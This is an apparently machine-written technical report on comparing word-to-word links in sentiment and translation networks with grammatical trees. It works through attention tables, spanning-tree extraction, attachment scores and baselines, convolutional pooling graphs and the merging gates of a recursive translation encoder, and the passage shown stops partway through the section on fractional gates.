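# Reading word-to-word dependencies from neural networks trained for sentiment and translation

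## Dependencies, learned weights and how the two are compared

As neural networks for sentiment classification or translation combine the words of a sentence, they compute numbers that link the words to one another. Depending on the network's design, a link may be a path through a pooling step (which keeps the largest values and discards the rest), a gate that controls how much of one phrase enters the next, or an attention weight. Kalchbrenner and colleagues examined such links in a sentiment network in 2014, and Cho and colleagues did the same for a translation network. Since then, researchers have compared the links with the grammatical structure that linguists assign to the same sentences. In most of these studies the network isn't trained on grammatical trees, so any grammar in the links has to come from the task, the text or the design of the network.

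### Dependency trees and constituent trees

A dependency is a directed grammatical link from one word to the word it depends on, its governor. In "The film was not good", "The" depends on "film" and "not" depends on "good". Most textbooks call the governor the "head", but this report uses "governor" to avoid confusion with the attention heads of neural networks.

*Dependency Parsing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) sets three conditions for a dependency tree. One word, the root, has no governor in the sentence, and every other word has exactly one. The third condition is that exactly one path leads from the root to each word, which rules out loops and disconnected parts.

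Under the most widely used annotation scheme, Universal Dependencies, the root of "The film was not good" is "good". Universal Dependencies is an open project with almost 200 treebanks (collections of sentences with their grammatical trees) in more than 100 languages. In its analysis of "Bill is honest", the adjective governs both "Bill" and "is". An early version of the guideline, Universal Dependencies' *cop*, states that when an adjective is the predicate of a noun phrase, the adjective is the root. Universal Dependencies' *Syntax* explains that content words vary less between languages than function words do, so dependencies should run mainly between content words, with function words attached to them as leaves. "Film", "was" and "not" therefore all depend on "good".

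Many grammarians disagree and would make "was" the root. "Not" would then most likely depend on "was", so the tree would no longer link it directly to "good". The same network can therefore score differently under different annotation schemes.

The other common kind of tree groups words into constituents instead of linking them. A constituent is made up of adjacent words that grammar treats as one unit. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing*, give the example of the noun phrase "three parties from Brooklyn". The whole phrase can stand before the verb "arrive", but "from" alone cannot. They also reproduce a tree from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated sentences, in which the subject of "That cold, empty sky was full of fire and light" forms one constituent and the rest forms another. Similarly, "The film was not good" divides into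 "The film" and "was not good".

Annotators usually make a treebank by running an automatic parser over the sentences and correcting its output by hand. Several of the studies of attention use a parser's uncorrected output, so their scores measure agreement with the parser, including its mistakes.

### What training on a task does

Sentiment classification assigns a label to a text. In the simplest version, the labels are positive and negative, and the network outputs a probability for each.

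A translation network usually has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the source sentence into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Some early designs use a single vector for the whole sentence, while later ones use one vector per word. The decoder then produces the translation word by word. At each step it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, given the encoder's vectors and the words already produced. Attention from the translation to the source sentence is called cross-attention, and attention between the words of one sentence is called self-attention.

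Both kinds of network learn by gradient descent. The network starts with random parameters and processes an example. A common measure of its error is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the right answer. If it gives "negative" a probability of 0.3 for "The film was not good", the error is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. Calculus then yields the slope of the error with respect to each parameter, and each parameter moves a small step against its slope:

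θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ

Here θ is a parameter, L is the error, ∂L/∂θ is the slope and η is the step size. After one step the probability might be 0.35 and the error 1.05. Training repeats this over many examples. For translation, L is the sum of the same quantity over all the words of a reference translation.

L has no term for governors or constituents. Training strengthens a link between "not" and "good" only if doing so lowers the error on the task. Even so, *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020), a broad survey, concludes that networks trained on language tasks do capture syntax. Much of its evidence comes from the vectors that networks compute for words, though, and those vectors can contain grammatical information that does not appear in the links between words.

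The two tasks also differ in how tightly they constrain those links. A sentiment network may get a single label for a whole sentence, and many different patterns of links can produce the right one. A translation network gets a target for every word it writes. Training on translation may well teach a network more grammar, but that is a guess until someone measures it.

### Learned parameters and connection weights

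People use "weight" to mean two things. One is a learned parameter, a number that training sets and the network then uses for every sentence. The other is a connection weight, which the network computes for each sentence from the learned parameters and the words, and which determines how strongly one position contributes to another.

Self-attention makes a good worked case. It is the central mechanism of the Transformer, the network design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. Take a sentence of n words, each with its own vector. The network has three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V. Multiplying a word's vector by each of them produces three new vectors for that word: a query, a key and a value. Stacking the queries of all the words as rows gives the matrix Q, and the keys and values give K and V in the same way. The output is then

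softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The formula is easiest to follow from the inside out.

1. Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped, so QKᵀ is a table with n rows and n columns. The entry in row i and column j is the dot product of word i's query and word j's key: multiply the matching numbers and add up the results.
2. The letter d stands for the length of a query or key. A dot product over d numbers tends to grow in proportion to √d, and dividing by √d offsets that growth. Without the division, one entry in a row could swamp the others and the slopes that training needs would shrink towards zero.
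3. Softmax works on one row at a time. It raises the constant e to the power of each entry and divides by the row's total. A row with the entries 0, 2 and 1 becomes 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. All the results are positive and each row sums to 1.
4. Multiplying by V gives each word a new vector, the average of all the value vectors, weighted by that word's row.

The matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V consist of learned parameters. The table that softmax produces consists of attention weights, which are one kind of connection weight. The attention weight between "not" and "good" differs between "The film was not good" and "Good actors do not save it", although the parameters are the same. The parameters alone do not contain a number for the link between two words in a particular sentence. Nearly every published "reading of the weights" uses tables of attention weights, one sentence at a time, and then averages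 a score over a treebank.

A Transformer also produces many such tables per sentence, because it has several layers and each layer runs several attention heads in parallel. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) examines networks with 24 layers and 16 heads per layer, which produce 384 tables per sentence. (BERT is trained to predict hidden words, not sentiment or translations, but the methods for reading its attention also apply to those networks.) The translation encoders in Limisiewicz and Mareček's survey have six layers with 8 or 16 heads each, so they produce 48 or 96 tables. With so many heads, the best one can look grammatical partly by luck. A fair comparison requires choosing the head on one set of sentences and scoring it on another, or giving the baseline the same search.

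### From a table of weights to a tree

Transformers add artificial markers at the start and end of a sentence and often split words into pieces. Before the comparison, Htut and colleagues removed the markers and summed the weights of the pieces, so that each row and column stood for a word in the treebank.

Suppose a head produces these invented weights for "The film failed". Each row shows how much one word attends to each of the words in the columns.

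| | The | film | failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| film | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| failed | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The obvious method is to take the other word on which each word has its largest weight as that word's governor, but this cannot produce a tree. If every word has a governor among the others, the links must contain a loop. Here, "film" is the governor of both "The" and "failed", and "The" is the governor of "film", so "The" and "film" form a loop.

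Knowing the root does not necessarily help. Make "failed" the root, so that it needs no governor, and "The" and "film" still govern each other, with "failed" now cut off from both. Three trees are possible with "failed" as the root:

| Governor of "The" | Governor of "film" | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| film | failed | 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 |
| failed | The | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 |
| failed | failed | 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 |

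The maximum spanning tree is the tree that connects all the words with the largest total link weight, which is 1.1 in this example. It also happens to be the correct grammatical analysis.

Longer sentences have too many possible trees to list, so the Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm finds the best one without listing them all. Each word first takes its best governor, as before. If that creates a cycle, the algorithm calculates how much the total would fall if the cycle were broken at each of its words. Moving "The" from "film" to "failed" lowers the total by 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Moving "film" from "The" to "failed" lowers it by only 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the algorithm makes that change and gets the tree with a total of 1.1. In a longer sentence, new cycles can appear, so the algorithm merges the cycle into a single node, runs again on the smaller graph, and unpacks the merged nodes at the end.

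The method comes from ordinary parsing. In *Non-projective Dependency Parsing using Spanning Tree Algorithms*, McDonald, Pereira and colleagues showed that if a tree's score is the sum of its links' scores, finding the best dependency tree amounts to finding a maximum spanning tree. In their example, "John saw Mary", the algorithm at first makes "John" and "saw" depend on each other, which a tree doesn't allow, and it then has to break the loop. An efficient version takes time proportional to the square of the sentence length. The algorithm also permits links that cross. In "John saw a dog yesterday which was a Yorkshire Terrier", the link between "dog" and the clause about the terrier crosses the link between "saw" and "yesterday". Crossing links are rare even in Czech, where word order is freer. In the Czech treebank they used, 23% of sentences had at least one crossing link, but fewer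 than 2% of all links crossed.

Parsers learn their link scores from annotated trees. Attention weights are not learned this way, and anyone who turns them into a tree has to make choices that affect the result, such as which word to use as the root. If any of the three words in the invented example may be the root, the best tree puts "film" there, with a total of 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3. This tree joins the same pairs of words as before, but the link between "film" and "failed" points the wrong way. Htut and colleagues took the root from the annotated tree and acknowledged that this might raise their scores slightly.

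Direction is also a choice, because the attention formula does not determine whether the attending word is the dependent or the governor. In the invented example, it is the dependent. In the graphs that Htut and colleagues built, links run outwards from the attending word, so it is the governor, but they ignored direction when scoring.

The algorithm returns a tree for any table of numbers, even a random one, so getting a tree out of a network is not evidence that the network has learned grammar. That evidence can only come from the tree's score.

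### Scores and trivial trees

The usual measure for dependency trees is the unlabelled attachment score (UAS), the share of words with the correct governor. It ignores the type of relation, such as subject or object. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a parser finds the right governor for five of the six words in "Book me the flight through Houston" but gives one of those five links the wrong type, so it scores 5/6 without labels and 4/6 with them. Attention weights carry no relation types, so studies of attention mostly report the unlabelled score, often in an undirected variant that counts a link as correct if it joins the right two words, regardless of which is the governor.

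Two simple rules can link the words in "The film was not good" without any parsing, given that "good" is the root. The first links each word to the next, and the second links every other word to "good", the word that carries the opinion.

| Word | Annotated governor | Next word | Always "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | film | film (right) | good (wrong) |
| film | good | was (wrong) | good (right) |
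| was | good | not (wrong) | good (right) |
| not | good | good (right) | good (right) |
| Score | | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The next-word rule uses no grammar and scores 50%, or 60% if the root is counted as a fifth word, as Jurafsky and Martin do. A trivial tree, such as a chain or a balanced binary tree, is one that a fixed rule builds without regard to grammar. Trivial trees do fairly well because many English dependents are right beside their governors, so a network's score means little until it is compared with a trivial tree's score.

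The baseline score also depends on the direction of the chain and on the treebank. If each word takes the previous word as its governor instead, the directed score on this sentence falls from 50% to zero, while the undirected score stays at 50%. Limisiewicz and Mareček quote baseline scores for right-branching chains of 35.08% on one English treebank and 27% on another. A network that scored 33% would fall short of the first and beat the second, so the baseline has to be computed on the same sentences as the network's score, with the same annotation and scoring.

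Each relation needs its own baseline. Htut and colleagues always guessed the most common distance between the two words in a given relation (an adjective, for instance, usually comes just before its noun). They also tested a copy of BERT with random parameters. The figures below are the percentages of links each method found, ignoring direction and using the best head for each relation.

| Relation | Trained BERT | Most common distance | Random BERT |
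|---|---|---|---|
| Verb and direct object | 86.4 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| Noun and adjective | 84.0 | 78.7 | 11.1 |

The middle column shows the difference between the two results for trained BERT, which would look equally impressive without it. Distance alone does not explain the result for the object head, whereas the adjective head scores only about five points higher than a one-line rule. The random network is a poor baseline here because both methods beat it easily.

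Constituent trees have a different measure. Precision is the share of the constituents in the proposed tree that also occur in the annotated tree, and recall is the share of the annotated constituents that the proposed tree contains. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Jurafsky and Martin count a constituent as correct only if its start, end and label all match. Trees read from a network have no labels, so only the start and end can be compared.

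Not counting single words, the annotated tree for the example has three constituents: "The film", "was not good" and the whole sentence. A binary tree that splits off one word at a time from the left has four: the whole sentence, "film was not good", "was not good" and "not good". Two of the four are right, so precision is 2/4, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 57%. A balanced binary tree that divides the five words into "The film" and "was not good", and then separates "was" from "not good", has a precision of 3/4, recall of 3/3 and F1 of 86%. No binary tree can score higher on this sentence, because each must have four constituents and the annotation has only three. The balanced tree's high score is luck, since the rule that builds it only counts words and cuts near the middle. Such luck averages out over a whole treebank, but it can explain much of why a handful of example trees in a paper look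 good.

### Resemblance and use

Links read from a network can support two separate claims. The first, resemblance, is that the links match annotated grammar better than a trivial tree does, which a treebank and a baseline can test. The second, use, is that the network's output depends on those links. Testing this requires removing or altering a link and checking whether the label or the translation changes.

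Attention links can resemble grammatical dependencies without affecting the network's output. An attention weight scales a value vector, so if that vector is close to zero, even a weight of 0.9 adds almost nothing to the result. A later layer may also discard the information a link carried, or a second head may carry the same information, so that deleting the first head has no effect.

A network can just as easily get a low UAS while relying on a genuine dependency. In "The film was not good", the link between "not" and "good" matters most for sentiment, because removing "not" reverses the verdict. Removing "The" would make almost no difference, yet UAS counts the two words equally. A network might link "not" to "good", link "The", "film" and "was" to "not", and base its verdict entirely on the first of these links. Only that link is correct, so the network's tree would get one governor in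 four right, half the score of the next-word chain.

Learned weights can also resemble dependencies for reasons other than grammar. The rule that attaches every word to "good" scored 75% above, and a sentiment network could learn to behave that way simply because opinion words decide its labels. The sentence "I watched a good film" can separate the two explanations. Its root is "watched", and "good" depends on "film", so attaching every word to "good" gets every governor wrong. If a test set were full of sentences like "The film was not good", such a network would appear to know syntax when it doesn't.

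Neural networks capture syntax without being taught it, which Limisiewicz and Mareček take as a sign that syntactic analysis is essential to language understanding in AI systems. That conclusion needs separate evidence, because a resemblance between learned weights and syntactic dependencies doesn't show that the network uses syntax. The most relevant evidence in their survey comes from Voita and colleagues, who removed attention heads from a translation network and measured how well it still translated.

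## The pooling graph of a convolutional sentiment network

A recursive neural network combines word vectors in the order set by a parse tree, so it needs a parser before it can classify a sentence. In *A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences*, Kalchbrenner, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2014) described a network that needs no parser. Their Dynamic Convolutional Neural Network (DCNN) slides short filters along the sentence, keeps the largest results and repeats the process on those. The results it keeps form a graph over the words. They called the graph's structure "somewhat akin" to that of a syntactic parse tree.

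### From word vectors to pooled features

The DCNN starts with a vector of d numbers for each word. In the sentiment experiments, d is 48, and the vectors start out random and change during training. Side by side, the vectors form a matrix with one column per word and one row per feature.

Next comes convolution. For each row, a filter of width m has m learned parameters. At each position, the network multiplies m neighbouring values in the row by these parameters and adds up the products. The DCNN uses wide convolution, in which the filter starts with only one end over the first word and stops with only the other end over the last word, with zeros filling the gaps. A row of s values becomes a row of s + m − 1. (In a narrow convolution the filter stays inside the sentence, which gives s − m + 1 values and covers the words at the edges less often than the others.)

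Pooling then shortens the row. Ordinary max pooling keeps only the largest value, which loses the order of the features and the number of times each one occurs. The DCNN uses k-max pooling, which keeps the k largest values in their original order but loses the distances between them. With k = 3, the row 4, 1, 6, 2, 5 becomes 4, 6, 5.

In the last layer k is a fixed number, k_top, so the classifier receives the same number of values however long the sentence is. In the earlier layers k depends on the length:

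k_l = max(k_top, ⌈(L − l)s / L⌉)

Here l is the layer number, L is the number of convolutional layers, s is the number of words in the sentence, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. Kalchbrenner and colleagues give the example of an 18-word sentence in a network with three layers and k_top = 3. The first layer keeps two thirds of 18, or 12 values per row, and the second keeps one third, or 6. In the third layer the fraction is zero, so k_top applies and 3 values remain. The formula reflects the assumption that simple features can occur more often than complex ones. In this example, it leaves room for 12 positive words in the first layer but only 6 negated phrases in the second.

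After pooling, the network adds a constant to each row and applies tanh, which squeezes every value to between −1 and 1. It also runs several sets of filters in parallel, each producing its own matrix, called a feature map. Every map in the second layer combines results from all the maps in the first.

Between convolution and pooling, a folding step adds the rows together in pairs, halving their number. Each filter works along one row at a time, so without folding the network would not combine values from different rows until the final classifier.

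The network that labels reviews as positive or negative has two convolutional layers. The first has filters of width 7 and 6 feature maps, and the second has filters of width 5 and 14 feature maps. Folding reduces the network's 48 rows to 24 and then to 12. With k_top = 4, the classifier at the top receives 12 × 4 × 14 = 672 numbers per sentence.

### Which words the graph joins

Each node in the feature graph is a value in one of the layers. An edge connects a value to one in the next layer if the filter used the lower value to compute the higher one. Pooling removes the nodes it does not select, and the nodes left after the last pooling step all connect to a single root.

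In this example, the seven words of "Not one scene in it is funny" have the invented values 4, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 5 in a single row. The network has two layers with filters of width 2, and k_top is 2. The example leaves out folding, the added constants and tanh. The first filter has the parameters 1 and 2, so each result is the left-hand value plus twice the right-hand one. The formula gives k_1 = ⌈7/2⌉ = 4.

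| Position | Words under the filter | Result | After pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start) Not | 0 + 8 = 8 | kept |
| 2 | Not one | 4 + 0 = 4 | kept |
| 3 | one scene | 0 + 2 = 2 | dropped |
| 4 | scene in | 1 + 0 = 1 | dropped |
| 5 | in it | 0 + 0 = 0 | dropped |
| 6 | it is | 0 + 2 = 2 | dropped |
| 7 | is funny | 1 + 10 = 11 | kept |
| 8 | funny (end) | 5 + 0 = 5 | kept |

Pooling leaves 8, 4, 11 and 5, so the results for "Not one" and "is funny" are now neighbours. If the second filter has parameters 1 and 1, it adds neighbouring values and produces 8, 12, 15, 16 and 5. The last pooling step keeps 15 and 16. The 15 is the sum of these two results, so the graph joins "not" to "funny", six positions away. Without the first pooling step, two filters of width 2 could only join words up to two positions apart.

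That link matters for sentiment, but it isn't a dependency. In Universal Dependencies, "funny" is the root, "scene" depends on it, and "not" is part of the phrase "not one scene". Joining "Not one" to "is funny" creates four possible links between words, and the dependency tree contains none of them.

If the value of "scene" rises from 1 to 3, "one scene" scores 6 instead of 2 and displaces "Not one" from the top four. The second filter then produces 8, 14, 17, 16 and 5. Pooling keeps the 17, which joins "one scene" to "is funny". The graph now contains a real dependency between the subject and its predicate, but "not" no longer has a path to the root.

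Pooling picks the largest values separately in each row of each feature map, so every row has its own subgraph. One row may keep "not" while another keeps "scene". Folding merges some of these subgraphs, but in the positive-or-negative network 12 of them still meet only at the root. The edge weights are the filters' learned parameters, which are the same for every sentence, so only the choice of surviving nodes changes.

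Turning all this into a dependency tree would take several arbitrary decisions. The edges run from words to features rather than from word to word, so no word is the governor of another. Above the first layer a node stands for a group of words, and it can feed several higher nodes, as "is funny" does in the example. (The gated encoder of Cho and colleagues, which merges neighbouring phrases, comes closer to a tree.)

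Kalchbrenner and colleagues did not score the graph against a treebank or claim that it was a parse. They wrote that it is "not limited to syntactically dictated phrases" and can also capture semantic relations that have no counterpart in a parse tree. This caution is sensible, but it makes the comparison with syntax hard to refute, because any edge that doesn't match the parse can be counted as semantic. With so many subgraphs, a reader can probably find an edge to support almost any link, so a fair test would need a fixed rule for extracting word pairs. It would also need a score for an untrained network, since random filters would produce a feature graph too.

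### Accuracy as evidence for the graph

Kalchbrenner and colleagues did measure accuracy. Their main sentiment test was the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews. *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) introduced it with sentiment labels for 215,154 phrases in the sentences' parse trees. The task has two versions, with either two or five classes from negative to positive.

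| Classifier | Structure it uses | Two classes (%) | Five classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCNN | Feature graph | 86.8 | 48.5 |
| Recursive network | Parse tree from a parser | 85.4 | 45.7 |
| Naive Bayes | Single words and adjacent pairs | 83.1 | 41.9 |
| Sum of word vectors | None | 80.5 | 42.4 |
| One convolution, max pooling | One sequence of words per row | 77.1 | 37.4 |

The DCNN beat the recursive network without using a parser. On the two-class task, its lead was 1.4 points, or about 25 of the 1,821 test sentences. Some of this lead may be due to chance in training. Zhang and Wallace (2015), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks*, repeatedly trained the same one-layer network on this task, and its accuracy ranged from 85.0% to 85.9% even though each figure was an average over ten splits of the data.

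The DCNN used no parser at test time, but it also had some indirect help from parse trees during training. Kalchbrenner and colleagues used the labelled phrases inside the training sentences as extra training examples. Those phrases are constituents, so the training data marked which groups of words form units. *Unraveling Feature Extraction Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and Lu, 2023) gives 98,794 training items for the two-class task with phrases included, compared with 6,920 whole sentences.

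Accuracy is limited evidence for the graph because simpler networks don't always do worse. Yoon Kim's *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (2014) describes a network with one convolutional layer and ordinary max pooling. Its graph is very shallow, since each filter contributes one short sequence of words attached directly to the root. *Multichannel CNN with Attention for Text Classification* (2020) lists scores for Kim's network of 87.2% on two classes and 48.0% on five, and for a variant of 88.1% and 47.4%. The comparison is imperfect because Kim's network started with word vectors trained on 100 billion words of news, and it did much worse with random ones.

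Zhang and Wallace made a cleaner comparison by changing only the pooling step in a one-layer network. They tried k-max pooling with k set to 5, 10, 15 and 20, and a single maximum consistently did better. They suggest that the position of a predictive phrase may not matter and that a few short phrases can predict the label better than the whole sentence. Goldberg reaches a similar conclusion in *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015), based on earlier experiments in which a single maximum over the whole text worked best for sentiment, while topic classification benefited from 20 separate regions. These results are evidence against the value of keeping the features in order. They are less informative about joining distant words, which needs a second layer.

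Kalchbrenner and colleagues' max-pooling baseline reached only 77.1%, which they attributed to pooling that discarded too much information. But that baseline passed just 48 numbers to its classifier, whereas Zhang and Wallace's standard network has 300 filters and averaged 85.5% with the same kind of pooling. Having too few filters may have been the bigger problem.

 

Denil, Demiraj and colleagues (2014), including two of the DCNN's designers, Kalchbrenner and Blunsom, changed the graph itself in *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network*. Each filter in their network covers all the rows of the word vectors at once, so the rows no longer have separate subgraphs and folding is unnecessary. With the same filter widths and numbers of maps as the DCNN, the network made 46 errors on 359 test tweets, compared with 45 for the DCNN. The two graphs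 are built differently but gave almost the same accuracy, so accuracy can't show that the edges of either one correctly describe language.

### What the filters detect

Kalchbrenner and colleagues also examined the filters directly. The first layer of the two-class network has six maps of 48 rows, which makes 288 feature detectors. For each detector, they ranked every seven-word sequence in the validation and test sets by how strongly it activated the detector, and they printed the top five for four detectors. One responds to praise, one to criticism, one to "not" and one to "too". They also report detectors for patterns such as "as ... as" and "with ... that".

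These lists resemble grammar, though some could come from a simpler mechanism. A first-layer detector multiplies seven numbers, one per word, by its parameters and adds up the results. If the number for "too" is large, sequences that repeat the word will tend to score highest. Four of the top five sequences for "too" contain it at least twice, and "too slow , too long and too" contains it three times. The list for "not" includes "not a moment that is not false", in which the two negations cancel out in meaning but may both raise the score.

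The lists also cover only the first layer, where every sequence is continuous. Links between distant words arise in higher layers, for which the paper gives no such lists. First-layer filters only score n-grams (sequences of n adjacent words), so finding n-gram detectors there is hardly surprising. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) calls this observation almost trivial for small convolutional classifiers.

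Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018) studied such filters more closely in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*. They trained one-layer networks with ordinary max pooling on film, product and business reviews, and split each n-gram's score into the contributions of its words. One filter in the product-review network gives "is surprisingly good" a score of 2.30 + 4.32 + 2.80 = 9.42 and "is not good" a score of 2.30 − 3.40 + 2.80 = 1.70. The filter therefore responds to negation, but through a penalty for "not" in the middle position that is the same whatever word comes next. It has no term for the relation between "not" and "good".

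A filter may also respond to more than one kind of phrase. In the business reviews, one filter detected phrases like "was super intriguing" as well as phrases that begin with "go wrong", which reviewers mostly use in "can't go wrong". A name based only on the first group would not describe the second, which made up 17% of the filter's n-grams.

The same study suggests that the network does not need all the values that survive pooling. Max pooling selects a value for every filter, even if no phrase in the text fits that filter. Jacovi and colleagues set a threshold for each filter, above which the class it favours matched the network's prediction at least 75% of the time, and replaced pooled values below the threshold with zero. This removed about 44% of the pooled values in the film-review network, and accuracy rose slightly. The DCNN may well keep even more irrelevant values, because k-max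 pooling must keep k values from every row. An edge in the feature graph can therefore exist only because a value was among the k highest in its row, even if no phrase fits the filter.

Sun and colleagues raise a further doubt about detectors for "not". They used the mathematics of infinitely wide networks to analyse how networks learn during gradient descent, and concluded that a convolutional network's score for a group of words can depend mainly on the sum of the words' separate scores. They also put "not" in front of adjectives from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. In a simple self-attention network, "not" made positive adjectives less positive, as it should, but made negative adjectives more negative. Their convolutional network showed a similar pattern.

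The likely reason is that "not" occurs in 2,086 negative training items and only 813 positive ones, so it gets a negative score of its own. A network that multiplied the representations of neighbouring words handled the negative adjectives better. A detector for "not" may therefore respond to it as a word common in bad reviews rather than as one that reverses another word. The DCNN might do better than Sun and colleagues' convolutional network, which has a single layer and adds up all its windows instead of pooling the largest values.

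Filters in deeper networks have broader roles. Na, Choe and colleagues (2019) studied networks that read text character by character, some trained to classify it and others to translate it, in *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*. They took the ten sentences that most activated each unit, split them into constituents with a parser and into word parts with another tool, and repeated each piece until it was as long as an average sentence. They called the pieces that then activated the unit most its "concepts". One unit in a translation network responded to "what", "who" and "where", which have similar grammatical roles.

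Since the longer candidates came from a parser, this method can't show that units respond more strongly to constituents than to other strings of words. In a network that sorted news by topic, it did show that the number of units for a concept correlated at 0.73 with the concept's frequency in the training text and at 0.49 with its effect on the network's error. Frequency and usefulness for the task may therefore explain much of what filters learn, including the parts that look grammatical. Naming a filter also requires interpretation. *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks* (2024) warns that there is no way to confirm that the context a human reader gives a phrase matches what the network has encoded.

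### From the prediction back to the words

Denil and colleagues offered a different way to find out which words matter. Their method starts from the network's prediction and reverses it, so that a review predicted to be positive gets the label "negative". It then computes the error for this false label and approximates it as a linear function of the input:

L(ỹ, f(x)) ≈ wᵀx + b

Here x is the text, f(x) is the prediction, ỹ is the reversed label, and w holds the slope of the error with respect to each word. The size of a word's slope is its saliency, so a small change to the representation of a high-saliency word would change the error a lot. One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all the words, and a similar calculation that stops at the sentence vectors ranks whole sentences.

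A test on IMDB film reviews showed that, by ranking sentences, the method finds those that express an opinion. The test used a separate Naive Bayes classifier trained on full reviews, which classified 83.03% of the full reviews correctly. Its accuracy was 82.67% when it received only the most salient 20% of each review's sentences, compared with 73.20% for the same share of random sentences. Using the first and last sentences gave only 68.62%, partly because many reviews open with the plot.

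Saliency comes closer than the feature graph to measuring what the network uses, because it depends on how the output responds to the input. However, the experiment tested sentences rather than words and used a different classifier for scoring. Saliency also applies to single words rather than pairs, so "not" and "good" could both have high values in a review without any sign that one modifies the other. Detecting a link would require changing both words together and checking whether the effect differs from the sum of the effects of changing each alone.

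## The merging gates of a recursive translation encoder

The translation encoder introduced in *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014) comes closer to providing a tree over the words than the convolutional sentiment network from the same year. No simple rule converts that network's feature graph into a tree. In the encoder, each unit represents a run of adjacent words, and three gates control how much the unit copies one of two shorter runs and how much it combines them. Cho and colleagues named the encoder the gated recursive convolutional neural network (grConv) and suggested that it might be doing "a kind of unsupervised parsing".

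### A pyramid of overlapping phrases

The words form the bottom level of a pyramid. Each unit on the second level combines two neighbouring words, each unit on the third combines two neighbouring units from the second, and so on up to a single unit, whose vector goes to the decoder. For "not very good", the second level contains "not very" and "very good", and the top unit combines them. Both phrases contain "very", which causes problems later. A sentence of T words needs T(T − 1)/2 units above the words, which is 3 for three words and 190 for twenty.

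The equations that Cho and colleagues printed place some children on the same level as their parent, apparently by mistake. Zhao, Lu and Poupart (2015), in *Self-Adaptive Hierarchical Sentence Model*, use cleaner indices. They write hⱼᵗ for the vector of unit j on level t, with the words on level 1. This unit covers t words, starting with word j. Its left child is hⱼᵗ⁻¹ and its right child is hⱼ₊₁ᵗ⁻¹. The network computes it in three steps:

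1. New composition: h̃ⱼᵗ = f(W_L hⱼᵗ⁻¹ + W_R hⱼ₊₁ᵗ⁻¹ + b_W)
2. Gates: (ω_l, ω_r, ω_c) = softmax(G_L hⱼᵗ⁻¹ + G_R hⱼ₊₁ᵗ⁻¹ + b_G)
3. Mixture: hⱼᵗ = ω_l hⱼᵗ⁻¹ + ω_r hⱼ₊₁ᵗ⁻¹ + ω_c h̃ⱼᵗ

The W and G matrices and the constants b_W and b_G are learned, and every unit in the pyramid shares them. For the nonlinear function f, Cho and colleagues used a rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and Zhao and colleagues used tanh.

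The network computes new gates for each unit from its two children. G_L and G_R have three rows each, so step 2 produces three scores, which softmax turns into three gates that sum to 1. For example, scores of 0, 1.1 and 1.8 become gates of about 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Each gate is a single number that multiplies a whole vector (2,000 numbers long in the translation network), so it is easy to draw the pyramid with one number on each edge.

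### What all-or-nothing gates would build

Cho and colleagues point out that if one gate in every unit were 1 and the other two were 0, the network would form a "tree-like structure". The "like" is necessary. Suppose that the top unit for "not very good" composes its two children. Each child can copy its left word, copy its right word or compose the two, which makes nine possible structures:

| | "very good" copies "very" | "very good" copies "good" | "very good" composes |
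|---|---|---|---|
| "not very" copies "not" | not + very | not + good | **not + (very good)** |
| "not very" copies "very" | very + very | very + good | very + (very good) |
| "not very" composes | (not very) + very | **(not very) + good** | (not very) + (very good) |

Only the two in bold are trees over the three words. The other seven leave out a word, use "very" twice, or do both. If the top unit copies a child instead of composing, at least one word is always lost. Copying "very good", for example, loses the negation. The equations allow these structures, although losing a word like "not" should raise the translation error.

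Forming a proper tree for a longer sentence requires long runs of copying. One correct analysis of "Obama is the President of the United States" separates "Obama" from the other seven words. To build this tree, the top unit composes a left child that covers the first seven words and a right child that covers the last seven. The left child must be a pure copy of "Obama", so its unit and the five below it must all copy to the left. If the lowest of them composes instead, the left part becomes "Obama is", and "is" appears in the structure twice.

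### Fractional gates

Trained gates are rarely exactly 0 or 1. Suppose the top unit for "not very good" has gates of 0.1 for its left child, 0.3 for its right child and 0.6 for the new composition, while the gates for "very good" are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. (All these figures are invented.) The top unit copies its right child with a weight of 0.3, and that weight splits according to the child's own gates:

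| Part of "very good" | Weight at the top |
|---|---|
| The word "very" | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 |
| The word "good" | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |
| The composed phrase "very good" | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |

The composed phrase therefore reaches the top as a straight copy with a weight of 0.21. The 0.1 for "not very" splits in the same way. The remaining 0.6 is the weight of the new composition of both children.

If f were linear, the multiplication could continue. If the gates for "not very" were 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, each structure in the table of nine would get 0.6 times the two gates that produce it. The tree that groups "very good" first would get 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.252, and the one that groups "not very" first would get 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036. The seven structures that aren't trees would together get the remaining 0.312, more than half of the total of 0.6.

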